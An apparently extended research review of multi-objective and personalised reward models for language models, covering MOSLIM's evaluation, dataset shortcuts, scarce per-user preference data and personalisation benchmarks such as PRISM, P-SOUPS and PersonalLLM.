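On 448 comparisons from HelpSteer2, an 8-billion-parameter model trained this way named the exact level 29.7% of the time, and was within one level 72.5% of the time and within two levels 92.9%. Random guesses would be exactly right 14% of the time and within one level 39% if all seven levels were equally common. On HelpSteer3, the model was exactly right about 55% of the time and within one level about 85%. When Afsharrad and colleagues fitted thresholds to other reward models after training, the best of them named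 the exact level on HelpSteer2 only 16% of the time, so a model has to learn strength of preference while it learns the rewards.

These models grade the difference between two answers, whereas MOSLIM grades one answer at a time, so the two 29% figures are not comparable. But MOSLIM's exact accuracy is also low, and many of its errors could likewise be near misses. The paper reports only exact matches, so readers can't tell whether the reward model confuses 4 with 5 or 1 with 5.

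### Whose grades does the model predict?

The helpfulness and honesty ratings come from UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 graded every answer from 1 to 5. *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) compared GPT-4's judgements of 400 pairs of answers with those of three students, allowing ties. GPT-4 agreed with an individual student 59.7% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing, and the students agreed with one another at similar rates. GPT-4 therefore predicted a student's judgement about as well as another student would, but a classifier that reproduced its grades perfectly would still disagree with individual people on many answers.

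This also changes what another MOSLIM result means. Zhang, Jiang and Yang asked GPT-4 to classify the test answers and found that their 72B model was up to 20 percentage points more accurate than GPT-4. But the correct classes were themselves GPT-4 ratings, given earlier with different instructions and, for UltraFeedback, with four answers side by side. The trained model was better at reproducing those ratings, but this doesn't show that it judges helpfulness better.

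Human ratings may be worth their cost. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) reports that a small model learned more from 20,000 human-rated samples in HelpSteer2 than from 240,000 GPT-rated ones in UltraFeedback.

### Uneven data

UltraFeedback supplies about 65,000 items for helpfulness and honesty, while the 3,000 for harmlessness come from UltraSafety. *Controllable Preference Optimization* (Guo, Cui and colleagues, 2024) introduced UltraSafety, which consists of harmful instructions, each with a jailbreak prompt and answers from four models. GPT-4 rated each answer 1 if it was harmless and 0 if harmful.

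The published table has no separate figures for the three objectives, and an average over such lopsided data can hide almost any result for harmlessness. If the test data had the same mix, harmlessness would make up about 4% of it. A harmlessness head that graded at random would then lower overall strength accuracy by only about two points compared with a perfect one.

The imbalance also affects accuracy on type, which ranges from 86% to 97%. GPT-4 rated each UltraFeedback answer for both helpfulness and honesty, so the model can only distinguish those answers from the harmlessness answers. With the training mix, a program that always answered "helpfulness and honesty" would be right 96% of the time, compared with 33% for picking one of the three objectives at random. That 96% is higher than 11 of the 12 type results in the table. Zhang, Jiang and Yang may have used a more balanced test set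 or a stricter measure, but they describe neither.

### Objective or source dataset?

Every harmlessness label comes from UltraSafety and every other label from UltraFeedback, so a model can classify the type correctly by recognising the dataset. This would be easy, because UltraSafety consists of harmful requests, while Cui and colleagues did not deliberately include safety conversations in UltraFeedback. MOSLIM may do this, but that is an inference. None of these studies tested whether its own reward model was recognising datasets, though several show that other models readily do so.

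Suh and Chang (2026), in *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling*, trained classifiers to tell which of seven collections a chatbot conversation came from. With the chatbot's answers hidden and obvious markers removed, the classifiers were right 53% of the time, against 14% for guessing. They correctly identified 86% of the conversations from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. On three of the collections, accuracy was 72.5% with the answers hidden and 94.2% with them visible. A reward model always receives the answers. The task is easier still when sources differ as plainly as computer code and encyclopedia articles. *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training* (2024) reports 98.25% accuracy on six such sources with a model of only 160 million parameters.

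Recognising the source would do no harm if the heads also learned to judge quality on every kind of prompt. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) ran the closest test of this in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*. They used a version of Anthropic's data, which has separate prompts for helpfulness and harmlessness, with synthetic labels for the missing combinations. They varied how often the objective matched the kind of prompt in training. When it always matched, the reward models did well on new matching examples but scored just below 55% on mismatched ones, where guessing gives 50%. Having a separate head for each objective did not prevent this.

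Accuracy on mismatched examples improved as training included more of them. Separate heads and a penalty for storing clues about which objective an example belonged to then helped, but neither could make up for a lack of mismatched examples in training.

MOSLIM's training data resemble the worst case in that experiment. Its harmlessness head was trained without labels on ordinary questions, and its other heads without labels on UltraSafety jailbreaks. Policy training then assigns objectives to prompts at random, so the harmlessness head can end up grading an answer about cooking. It may still work on such answers, because MOSLIM grades single answers and Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested comparisons. But its accuracy on UltraSafety is no evidence that it does.

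Helpfulness and honesty have a different problem. GPT-4 tends to give the same answer similar grades on different qualities. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar found a correlation of 0.63 between two other UltraFeedback ratings, truthfulness and instruction-following. They trained reward models to predict a preference based 25% on truthfulness and 75% on instruction-following. When the two ratings had a correlation of 0.6 in training, accuracy was 67.8% on data like the training data but 59.7% on data where the ratings conflicted. MOSLIM's honesty head could likewise be grading general quality and still appear accurate on UltraFeedback.

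A simple check would be to hide the answers and see whether the model can still name the objective from the prompt. If it can, its accuracy on type doesn't measure how well it judges answers. A stronger test would be to rate the same answers for all three objectives, including harmful answers to ordinary questions and helpful refusals of dangerous ones.

### Policies trained with these classifiers

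Zhang, Jiang and Yang tested 7-billion-parameter policies on three benchmarks: MT-Bench for helpfulness, HaluEval 2.0 for honesty, and HackaPrompt, a collection of jailbreak attempts, for harmlessness. The scores appear to use the labels' scales, which go up to 5 for helpfulness and honesty and up to 1 for harmlessness. Each cell gives the three scores in that order, using the 7B reward model.

| Method | Coarsest categories | Finest categories |
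|---|---|---|
| MOSLIM | 3.54, 3.16, 0.79 | 3.14, 3.01, 0.76 |
| RiC | 3.16, 3.05, 0.78 | 2.99, 2.88, 0.75 |
| Rewarded Soups | 2.85, 3.01, 0.75 | 2.60, 2.83, 0.74 |
| Weighted sum | 2.28, 2.62, 0.72 | 2.00, 2.45, 0.69 |

MOSLIM scores highest everywhere and needed the least computing, 164 GPU hours against 196 for the weighted sum, 300 for RiC and 400 for Rewarded Soups. Its lead over RiC in helpfulness is substantial with coarse categories but shrinks as they get finer. Its leads over RiC in honesty and harmlessness are doubtful, because a second table in the paper gives different results for what looks like the same MOSLIM setup. The two tables differ by up to 0.13 for honesty and 0.05 for harmlessness, while the leads are at most 0.13 and 0.01.

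MOSLIM's best helpfulness score in the table came from the categories with only one strength for helpfulness. The researchers don't say whether they left out poorly rated answers when they built that version. If they didn't, the reward model had no way to learn which answers were more helpful. The policy's success is therefore weak evidence that it learned from the strength classes. Changing the training algorithm also raised helpfulness more than improving the classifier did. With the coarsest categories, a 72B reward model raised helpfulness from 3.54 to 3.63, while switching to a version of DPO that trains on freshly written answers raised it to 3.82.

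A separate test, using the finest categories, measured how closely the policy follows the requested strength. As the requested helpfulness rose from 1 to 5, the measured score rose from 2.5 to 3.8, and honesty rose from 2.51 to 3.79. The policy clearly responds, but its scores cover only about a third of the scale. Harmlessness barely changed, from 0.72 to 0.77. Guo and colleagues had much wider control when they trained for one objective at a time using GPT-4's ratings, without a classifier in between. On a ten-point scale, their harmlessness score went from 1.6 to 7.6 and their helpfulness score from 1.3 to 6.9. The models and scoring differed, but the comparison suggests that MOSLIM's weak control over harmlessness is not inherent in the task.

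MOSLIM's training prompts named up to three objectives, but its control tests covered only single objectives and pairs. With helpfulness and harmlessness both set to the maximum, the policy scored 3.77 on helpfulness and 0.87 on harmlessness. Oddly, harmlessness was higher here than when the prompt asked for harmlessness alone, and the paper does not explain why. The paper has no limitations section, though it does remark that even the 72B model reached only 0.38 on the finest strengths, then claims that such models still help in training.

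### Why a weak classifier can train a policy but not certify it

That claim is plausible, because exact accuracy depends only on which class the classifier rates most likely, while the reward uses the probability of the requested class. Suppose the requested strength is 5 and the policy writes two answers that both deserve it. The classifier rates 4 most likely for each, so it gets both wrong. But if it gives strength 5 a probability of 35% for one answer and 20% for the other, the policy still learns to write more answers like the first. The policy benefits whenever the answer that better fits the request gets the higher probability more often than not.

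Random errors also tend to cancel over thousands of answers. Afsharrad and colleagues saw a similar effect when they corrupted the labels used to train a reward model. Moving every label one level up or down at random left the model's average RewardBench score almost unchanged, at 0.846 compared with 0.843. Replacing half the labels with random ones lowered the score only to 0.757.

When the same classifier is used to train a policy and to measure the result, its errors inflate the measured improvement. Suppose its score is an answer's true quality plus an unrelated error, both following bell curves, and the errors have nine times the variance of quality. Answers that score 5 points above average are, on average, 0.5 points better, and the other 4.5 points are error. A policy that learns to write such answers has improved, but the classifier overstates the improvement tenfold. Another evaluator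 with unrelated errors would measure an average improvement of about 0.5 points.

Systematic errors lead to worse outcomes. If the classifier mistakes length for helpfulness, the policy learns to write longer answers, and the classifier's score rises even if the answers get less helpful. Testing on new prompts with the same classifier would not reveal the problem, because it would make the same mistake.

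A credible check therefore needs an evaluator whose mistakes differ from the reward model's. The MOSLIM paper doesn't say who or what scored the policies on the three benchmarks. If it was GPT-4, the evaluator was separate from the reward model but had supplied the ratings that the reward model learned to imitate. Guo and colleagues used GPT-4 for the same three benchmarks and also had people score their method's results. The average human scores for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness were 7.05, 8.55 and 7.12, close to GPT-4's 7.11, 8.66 and 7.30. Their main comparison has no human scores for the competing methods, so the human check supports their method's scores but not its lead over the others.

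## How much preference data does each person or type need?

MOSLIM had tens of thousands of grades to learn from because GPT-4 supplied them. A personalised reward model has to learn from the judgements of the person it serves, and in most public datasets each person made a couple of dozen at most. Researchers have found several ways to work with so little data. Each adds an assumption, often about how people resemble one another, and the prediction depends entirely on that assumption when the person has judged nothing relevant.

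### Judgements per person

*Drift* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) counts the judgements per user in five datasets. The table adds Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare two anonymous chatbots. Its figures are based on the totals in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, which reports 33,000 conversations from 13,383 people.

| Dataset | Who judged | Judgements per user |
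|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | People | about 2.5 |
| PersonalSum | People | 2.7 |
| PRISM | People | 19.5 |
| Multifacet | GPT-4 playing personas | 3 |
| Perspective | GPT-4 playing personas | 7,645 |
| PersonalLLM | Reward models | 9,402 |

The number of judgements per person depends on what counts as a judgement. PRISM participants each held five or six conversations and rated several answers at every turn. SynthesizeMe split these sets of answers into pairs and, after filtering, had a median of 22 pairs per person. But each person's pairs came from a median of five conversations, so they cover few topics, and pairs that share an answer are not independent evidence.

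Some paid annotators judged far more. To simulate scarce data, *One Adapts to Any* (2026) trained on at most 100 or 150 comparisons per person from Reddit TLDR, a dataset of comparisons between summaries. It kept all the data from PRISM because each participant had so few dialogues.

Many large datasets don't record who made each judgement, most likely because an ordinary reward model doesn't use this information. UltraFeedback has no people to record, because GPT-4 did the rating. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, point out that data collectors already have the anonymous rater numbers that personalisation needs. If collectors publish the data without those numbers, nobody else can tell whether 1,000 judgements came from 1,000 people or from ten.

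### Learning from one person alone

Kim and colleagues measured how accurate a reward model can be when trained on only one person's data. Models with one or two billion parameters stayed below 60% accuracy when trained on fewer than 500 examples from a single simulated person. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on the simulated person's full set, usually thousands of examples, exceeded 85%. They also tested six real PRISM users who had more than 50 comparisons each. Models trained on 10 to 40 of one user's comparisons did little better than guessing.

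The Drift method starts from about 40 attributes that its researchers chose, such as "emotional" or "concise". It scores answers on each attribute much as MATO does, using prompts like "You are an emotional AI assistant". It then uses the person's comparisons only to set the weight of each attribute. On the simulated people, Drift did better with 50 examples than an ordinary reward model did with 500. It also reached about 70% accuracy for one of the PRISM users with 50 examples. Drift needs fewer examples because it assumes that the list covers what people care about. If someone's main concern is missing from the list, more comparisons won't help.

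### Features learned from everyone

Barreto and colleagues learn the attributes from everyone's comparisons instead of writing a list. Their *reward-feature model* gives person h the reward

r_h(answer) = w₁ × φ₁(answer) + … + w_d × φ_d(answer)

The features φ are the same for everyone, but each person has their own weights w. SharedRep-RLHF does something similar for groups. During training, the system learns the features and the raters' weights together. When a new person arrives, it freezes the features and fits only that person's weights, using ordinary logistic regression.

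Suppose there are three features (detail, warmth and caution) and everyone either likes (+1) or dislikes (−1) each of them. That allows eight kinds of person. A newcomer makes three comparisons, and we assume for simplicity that they always pick the answer with the higher reward.

| First answer's lead in detail, warmth, caution | Choice | What the choice reveals |
|---|---|---|
| 2, −1, 0 | First | Likes detail |
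| 0, 2, −1 | Second | Dislikes warmth |
| 1, 1, 3 | First | Likes caution |

The newcomer's weights are therefore 1, −1 and 1. If another answer scores 1 higher than its alternative in both detail and warmth but 1 lower in caution, its reward is 1 lower, so the newcomer should prefer the alternative.

Each of these three comparisons halved the number of possible people, which is the best a single comparison can do on average when all the possibilities are equally likely. With 13 features there are 8,192 kinds of person, so identifying one takes at least 13 comparisons. Identifying someone who sometimes chooses inconsistently takes more.

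Barreto and colleagues tested the model on simulated users of this kind. They defined 13 features that a program can measure, such as an answer's length or its number of adverbs, and assigned each user a like or dislike for each. The reward model had to learn its own features from UltraFeedback answers. With 10 comparisons from each of 500 new users, it predicted about 70% of their preferences. Fitting new weights to features from a pooled model did no better than using the pooled model unchanged, so the features have to come from training that distinguishes between raters.

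A second test used existing reward models as simulated users, eight on one dataset and ten on another. The researchers trained on all but one of these users, then adapted to the remaining one with 50 comparisons. The reward-feature model matched or beat the pooled model in most cases. The simulated users had learned from human judgements, but no individual person took part in either test.

### More raters or more judgements from each?

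Barreto and colleagues also proved a bound on how far the loss measured on m raters, with n judgements each, can be from the loss over the whole population. For any given model, with probability 1 − δ, the difference is at most

(1 / 3m) × [g + √(g² + 18 × g × m × (W/n + B))]

where g = ln(2/δ). W is how much the loss varies between one rater's judgements, averaged over raters, and B is how much the average loss varies from rater to rater. The loss runs from 0 to 1.

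Only W is divided by n, so more judgements from the same people reduce the uncertainty about those people but not the effect of B, which only more raters can reduce. Suppose W is 0.04, B is 0.01 and δ is 0.05, and a developer can afford 10,000 judgements.

| Raters | Judgements each | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0.043 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.011 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.006 |

With 100 raters, even unlimited judgements from each would lower the bound only to 0.042.

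The bound is smallest when every judgement comes from a different rater, but it only describes how well the training loss represents the population. It doesn't guarantee that anyone's weights can be learned, since one judgement can't determine 13 weights. The extension of the theory to new users assumes extra judgements from each person for fitting the weights. A sensible design therefore has many raters, each with enough judgements to estimate their weights.

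### Borrowing from people who chose alike

*CoPL* (Choi, Cho and colleagues, 2025) predicts a user's preferences from those of similar users, much as online shops recommend products by finding customers who bought the same things. It builds a network that links each user to the answers they preferred or rejected. Information passes along the links from a user to an answer and on to other users who judged it, so users with similar choices get similar vectors even if they never judged the same pair. A new user's vector is a weighted average of the vectors of users who preferred the same answers, with more weight on those whose predicted choices better match the new user's choices.

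The test used 10,000 simulated users built from UltraFeedback's ratings. It had either two types of user, with eight judgements per user, or four types, with 16. The table shows a 2-billion-parameter model's accuracy for 100 new users.

| | Two types | Four types |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled model | 62.8% | 55.7% |
| VPL | 60.8% | 54.0% |
| CoPL | 63.9% | 61.6% |
| Separate models for the true types | 64.7% | 61.3% |

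CoPL nearly matches models that have the true types and all the data. The pooled model scored 62.8% for two types, but for users seen in training, it scored 75% on pairs where the types agree and only 50%, no better than guessing, on pairs where they disagree.

Each user supplied only a few judgements, but they added up to 40,000 per type, both with two types of 5,000 users giving eight judgements each and with four types of 2,500 users giving 16 each. In the two-type case, a user's eight judgements only had to show which type the user belonged to. The two types disagreed on about half the test pairs. If they disagreed on the same share of survey pairs, only 0.3% of users would have given eight judgements that revealed nothing about their type.

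Real datasets are far from this. The filtered PRISM data contain 16,705 pairs from 723 people, so a type that made up 5% of them would have supplied about 800 pairs. CoPL also needs people to judge the same answers. Choi and colleagues drew all the judgements from a pool of about 26,000 pairs, so a user with eight judgements shared a pair with about 25 others on average. People who write their own prompts, as on Chatbot Arena, seldom see the same answers, so the network would have few links to follow. The method's central assumption is that people who agreed on a few answers will agree on others. This was true of the simulated users because all users of the same type were given identical preferences.

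### A description in words

SynthesizeMe tries to get more out of each comparison by inferring why the person chose as they did. A language model guesses which answer the person preferred and gives a reason, and the system discards the reasons behind wrong guesses. It tries ten selections of the remaining reasons, keeps the selection that best predicts held-back comparisons, and turns it into a written persona. It then picks a few of the person's past comparisons to show alongside the persona.

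The data for this test came from real users: 131 from Chatbot Arena, with a median of seven comparisons each, and the 723 from PRISM. The final test used only some of the users in each group. The results below are for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. In the first four rows, the language model judges the answers directly, and in the last two, the researchers also trained it on comparisons.

| | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
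|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 56.7% | 54.4% |
| Persona only | 53.7% | 53.8% |
| Past comparisons only | 62.0% | 57.8% |
| Persona and past comparisons | 62.0% | 57.0% |
| Pooled reward model | 71.5% | 63.5% |
| Pooled reward model with persona | 72.2% | 64.0% |

With this model, the persona added nothing to the raw comparisons. For a smaller model with 8 billion parameters, a persona written using instructions from the larger model did raise accuracy on Chatbot Arena, from 53.7% to 59.2%. The pooled reward model, trained on thousands of other people's comparisons, beat every version that relied on the person's own few comparisons. Adding personas to it gained less than a point, well within the margin of error.

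Seven comparisons are too few to check an explanation properly. If two are held back for testing, a random guesser gets both right a quarter of the time, and at least one of ten independent guessers does so 94% of the time. The personas also seem rather generic. PRISM participants had written down what they wanted from a chatbot, and GPT-4o mini judged whether each persona matched these statements. The 70-billion-parameter model's personas matched their own user 56% of the time and a randomly chosen user 46–47% of the time. Where the evidence has gaps, a persona reflects the language model's assumptions about what such a person would like.

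### When more comparisons stop helping

Accuracy often levels off after a few comparisons. *P-GenRM* (2026) tested a personalised reward model on real Chatbot Arena users and measured accuracy of 59.8% with one comparison per user, 64.6% with two, 72.7% with three and 72.5% with four. The researchers settled on three. Others use similar amounts. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026), for example, gives each simulated user four. But SynthesizeMe's accuracy on Chatbot Arena kept rising by about 0.8 points per extra comparison over a range of two to 15 comparisons.

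Accuracy can level off before the system has learned what the person wants. In the CoPL experiment, even models trained on the true types scored only 61–65%. Choi and colleagues suspect that their small language models missed subtle differences between answers. Their network, which doesn't read the text, predicted 84–90% of choices among answers already in the survey. The difficulty was recognising the same preferences in new text, and extra comparisons from each user wouldn't help much with that.

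### Training on answers nobody judged

*PerSPL* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, October 2026) supplements a person's scarce judgements with single unlabelled answers, which are easy to generate. The model first learns from the person's labelled comparisons. It then predicts whether that person would like or dislike each unlabelled answer, keeps the confident predictions and trains on them as if they were the person's own judgements.

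This requires scores that are comparable across prompts, but comparisons fix only the gap between two answers' scores. Xu and colleagues therefore add a penalty that pulls the average of each pair's two scores towards zero. With the penalty, the unlabelled answers raised accuracy for users seen in training by 0.5 to 1.8 points, whereas without it they lowered accuracy by 3 to 6.5 points.

The next table shows accuracy for new users.

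| Data | Users | Comparisons per new user | Pooled model | Best earlier personalised method | PerSPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM | Simulated | 9 | 89.0% | 94.0% | 95.5% |
| HelpSteer2 | Simulated | 10 | 63.2% | 70.9% | 71.2% |
| Reddit TLDR | Real | 50 | 64.3% | 69.8% | 70.1% |
| Chatbot Arena | Real | 12 | 78.1% | 78.4% | 81.0% |

PerSPL came first in every test, though often narrowly. In the four settings where the researchers left out the unlabelled answers, scores for new users fell by between 0 and 0.6 points. They didn't try this on Chatbot Arena, where PerSPL's lead for real people is largest. The Chatbot Arena test had only 38 users, half of them new, because few people had made enough comparisons. The paper's confidence intervals come from resampling five training runs, so they don't show how much the result would change with other people.

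Xu and colleagues also varied which language models wrote the unlabelled answers, using simulated users and labels that were wrong 20% of the time. The gain was 3.2 points when the same models had written the labelled and unlabelled answers, and 0.7 points when different models had. The method relies on the model's confident guesses being right, which becomes less likely as the answers get less familiar. Choi and colleagues tried something similar without a confidence threshold, and accuracy fell slightly.

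*Limited Preference Data?* (Tao, Du and Li, 2025) creates new answers without generating text. Its method, LENS, compresses the list of numbers with which a language model represents each answer to 16 numbers. It then adds a little random noise, expands the result again and treats it as a new answer. Noisy versions of a preferred answer count as preferred to noisy versions of the rejected one.

Reward models were trained on 1,000 human comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, with and without the synthetic pairs. Each reward model then picked the best of 16 answers to new prompts, and Skywork, a stronger reward model, scored the picks. The average score rose from 1.43 to 2.20 when synthetic pairs expanded the data to eight times its original size. Generating and labelling extra answers as text raised the score to 1.93 at best, and the generation took 18 times as long.

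LENS pools comparisons made by real people and doesn't distinguish between individual users. It assumes that small changes to an answer don't reverse a preference. Tao and colleagues proved that this holds approximately when the noise is small and the original gap in reward is large, so the assumption is least reliable for pairs with similar rewards. The 8,000 pairs still contain only 1,000 human judgements. If none came from a religious user who wants faith affirmed, adding noise won't supply that preference.

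### Combining several forms of feedback

A comparison gives little information because it has only two outcomes. People could also rate answers, correct them or describe what they want. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) simulated six forms of feedback: ratings, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions of good and bad situations, and comparisons between such descriptions. The study used ten simulated environments, seven involving robots and three involving driving, and no language models. A program, not people, generated the feedback from the environment's true reward.

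Descriptions generally worked best and were robust to errors, though Metz and colleagues acknowledge that they would be hard to collect from people. Averaging the reward models from all six forms matched the best single form in one environment, but did no better than the average single form in another. The experiment did not test whether combining forms helps when data is scarce, because each form had 10,000 examples and the combination used all of them. Combining the forms also depends on them reflecting the same underlying reward, which they did here because one program produced them all. This would not be true of someone who says they want blunt criticism but keeps choosing praise.

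Extra signals may also help least when data is scarcest. *ResponseRank* (2025) adds estimates of preference strength to ordinary comparisons. With half the training data, the version based on agreement between annotators scored 49.5, compared with 46.2 for a standard reward model. With a tenth of the data, it scored 30.0 and the standard model scored 33.2. Both differences are smaller than the typical variation between runs.

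The best evidence for combining forms of preference in language models comes from *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*. Its reward model has two output layers that use the same features. One learns to predict comparisons, and the other learns to predict ratings for qualities such as correctness and verbosity. In a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 20,000 human-rated answers, the ratings layer scored 66.0 on RewardBench. Its score rose to 79.9 when the model also learned from 40,000 comparisons. Adding ratings also helped the comparison layer, raising its score from 64.2 to 71.0 in a 2-billion-parameter model.

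The theory behind this result assumes that the answers people prefer also tend to have higher average ratings. This is reasonable for a crowd but can fail for an individual, and the tests used only pooled data. HelpSteer2 rates complexity and verbosity alongside helpfulness, so someone who wants short, plain answers may prefer the one with the lower average. If that person has made only three comparisons, a system that supplements them with ratings could favour the long answers they dislike.

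## What do the benchmarks contain, and can a system pass them without learning preferences?

Because real people supply so few judgements, researchers mostly compare personalised reward models on simulated users. Five datasets recur in these comparisons, and their makers defined the users in different ways. Some of these definitions let a system score well without learning much about what anyone prefers.

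### Where the users come from

Poddar and colleagues built two datasets, UF-P-2 and UF-P-4, from UltraFeedback's ratings to test VPL. UF-P-2 has one type of user who always prefers the answer rated more helpful and another who always prefers the one rated more honest. UF-P-4 adds types for instruction-following and truthfulness. Both datasets leave out pairs of answers on which all the user types agree.

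In UF-P-2, this leaves only pairs where the more honest answer is also the less helpful one. A system could therefore predict every choice made by users of the honesty type by ranking answers for helpfulness and reversing the order, without any notion of honesty. It would only need to know whether to reverse the ranking for a given user, which it could learn from a single past choice. UF-P-4 is less artificial because its types partly agree. Leaving ties aside, they split three to one or two to two on every pair, so a pooled model can be right for 75% of users on some pairs and only 50% on others.

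Different papers use the name UF-P-2 for different versions of the data. Choi and colleagues made their version from the UF-P-4 pairs, and its two types, helpfulness and honesty, agree on about half of them. Their pooled model scored about 62%. *Using Context Is Not Enough* follows the original design, and its pooled model scored 50%. A personalised model with 60% accuracy would look like a failure on the first version, where it falls below the pooled model, and a modest success on the second.

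P-SOUPS, from Joel Jang and colleagues, defines its users by the level of expertise, informativeness and style they want in answers. Each dimension has two opposed options, giving eight possible profiles. A language model wrote the answers while following different profiles, so the answers differ in just the ways the users care about.

PersonalLLM simulates users with reward models. Each user chooses the answer that its reward model scores higher, and weighted mixtures of the scores create more users. *Using Context Is Not Enough* mixes ten reward models to create 100 users for training and another 20 for testing.

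TL;DR is the only one of the five benchmarks with preferences from real people. Annotators compared two summaries of the same Reddit post, and the dataset records who made each judgement.

In *When Personalization Meets Reality*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured disagreement in three of these datasets. They used six P-SOUPS users (presumably one for each option), eight PersonalLLM users and the five TL;DR annotators who had judged the most pairs.

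| Dataset | Users or types | Real or simulated | Pairs with any disagreement | Pairs where at least 30% oppose the majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UF-P-2 | 2 | Simulated | 100% (about half in Choi and colleagues' version) | – |
| UF-P-4 | 4 | Simulated | 100% | – |
| P-SOUPS | 6 | Simulated | 100% | 98% |
| PersonalLLM | 8 | Simulated | 87% | 16% |
| TL;DR | 5 | Real | 49% | 27% |

The 87% figure for PersonalLLM overstates how much its users differ. One of the eight users opposes the majority on 67% of pairs, and so is among the dissenters in about three quarters of all disagreements.

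### How much could personalisation gain?

Dong and colleagues define the *room for personalisation* as the gap between a pooled model's accuracy and the consistency of each person's own choices. Simulated users never contradict themselves, so a perfect model could predict their choices 100% of the time. Dong and colleagues think real people's consistency is unlikely to exceed 90%. Nobody knows the figure for the TL;DR annotators, because measuring it would require asking them the same questions again.

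They also calculated how often the majority's choice matches each user's. The figures are 51–59% for P-SOUPS, 33–93% for PersonalLLM and 81–87% for TL;DR. The average of these figures across users is the highest accuracy a pooled model could reach. A pooled model that scores 50% on P-SOUPS is therefore not much worse than the best possible pooled model.

The study compared eight methods, of which only VPL, GPO and the personalised RM were designed to learn individual preferences. The table shows average accuracy with the largest amount of training data.

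| Method | How it works | PersonalLLM | TL;DR | P-SOUPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing reward model | No further training | 62% | 65% | 51% |
| Pooled model | Trains on everyone's comparisons | 74% | 64% | 49% |
| Separate models | Trains one model per user | 86% | 62% | 80% |
| Conditional model | Puts the user's ID in the prompt | 72% | 61% | 50% |
| Retrieval | Shows a language model the user's three most similar past comparisons | 51% | 49% | 48% |
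| VPL | Infers a hidden variable for each user | 74% | 64% | 62% |
| GPO | Trains a small network to predict choices from a few examples | 81% | 59% | 51% |
| Personalised RM | Learns a vector for each user, and also trains without it | 88% | 68% | 86% |

On P-SOUPS, the personalised RM was 36 percentage points more accurate than the conditional model. Both models received the user's identity as input, but only the personalised RM used it. The personalised RM is closely related to P-DPO. Its training loss has one part that uses the user's vector and another that does not, so the model can learn both what users have in common and how they differ.

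The results for real people are much less impressive. On TL;DR, only the personalised RM beat the existing reward model, which had no training on these annotators, and the margin was 3 points. Dong and colleagues attribute this to the lack of disagreement among annotators. That explains why the methods hardly differ, but not why they all score so low. Following the majority would have matched each annotator at least 81% of the time, so the models were mostly failing to predict what the annotators agreed on.

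This also reveals a weakness in the definition of room for personalisation. If the TL;DR annotators were 90% consistent, the room would be 90 − 64 = 26 points, the same as for PersonalLLM (100 − 74). But the best personalised method beat the pooled model by only 4 points on TL;DR, compared with 14 on PersonalLLM. Measuring from the majority's accuracy instead of the pooled model's would put the room on TL;DR at 3 to 9 points, which fits the 4-point gain better.

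The amount of data matters too. With 1,000 training samples from P-SOUPS, the personalised RM scored 55%, compared with 74% for separate models. With 10,000, the personalised RM scored 83% and the separate models 79%. If the six users supplied equal shares of the 1,000 samples, each gave about 167, more than eight times as many as the average PRISM participant.

### The user who disagrees with everyone

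Average scores don't show how the methods perform on PersonalLLM's outlier, the user who opposes the majority on 67% of pairs. The pooled model predicted this user's choices correctly 35% of the time, which is worse than chance. A separate model reached 71%. The personalised RM, the best method on average, reached only 57%.

GPO did best for the outlier, with 81%, but scored below 50% for two of the other users. VPL's accuracy matched the pooled model's for all eight users, to the nearest percentage point. If the table is right, VPL had learned nothing about which user was judging.

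Dong and colleagues also tested new PersonalLLM users, for whom the pooled model was 74% accurate. With 30 comparisons from each new user, GPO reached 83%, and with 100 it reached 85%, as accurate as separate models trained on the full dataset. Borrowing the model of the most similar existing user gave 73–75%, and briefly retraining the pooled model on the new user's comparisons gave 71–73%. GPO's result shows that a system can adapt from a realistic amount of data when it was trained on similar users and the new user is perfectly consistent, but real users may meet neither condition.

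### Losses in safety and reasoning

Learning one person's tastes might damage a reward model's judgement in other areas. Dong and colleagues call this damage the "personalization tax". They tested a reward model that was already good at recognising safe and well-reasoned answers on RewardBench, before and after training it on individual users' preferences.

| Training data | Method | Safety | Reasoning | Chat | Difficult chat |
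|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Existing model | 92% | 84% | 96% | 60% |
| PersonalLLM | Separate models | 88% | 83% | 94% | 55% |
| PersonalLLM | Pooled | 83% | 75% | 91% | 47% |
| TL;DR | Separate models | 93% | 84% | 97% | 62% |
| TL;DR | Pooled | 87% | 83% | 95% | 58% |
| P-SOUPS | Separate models | 82% | 77% | 76% | 58% |
| P-SOUPS | Pooled | 70% | 58% | 65% | 49% |

The paper reports losses of up to 20% on safety and reasoning, but in its detailed results for separate models, the 20-point loss is in ordinary chat. Accuracy there fell from 96% to 76% after training on P-SOUPS, while safety fell by 10 points and reasoning by 7.

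These losses are still serious, but they probably come from further training on narrow data, made worse by comparisons that contradict one another, rather than from personalisation. Pooled training, which does not personalise, did more damage in every column on all three datasets, including a 22-point loss in safety and a 26-point loss in reasoning on P-SOUPS. A developer who gave up personalisation but trained on the same data would end up with a less safe reward model.

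### Twenty-one reasons for preferring an answer

Dong and colleagues' three tests covered 19 users in total. *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou, 2025) helps show how varied preferences are outside such tests. The researchers studied 18,319 choices between two answers, made by visitors to Chatbot Arena. They showed GPT-4o each question, both answers and the visitor's choice, and asked it for the likely reasons. GPT-4o gave 4,469 different descriptions, which it then sorted into 230 categories. The researchers kept the 21 that applied to at least 1% of the choices.

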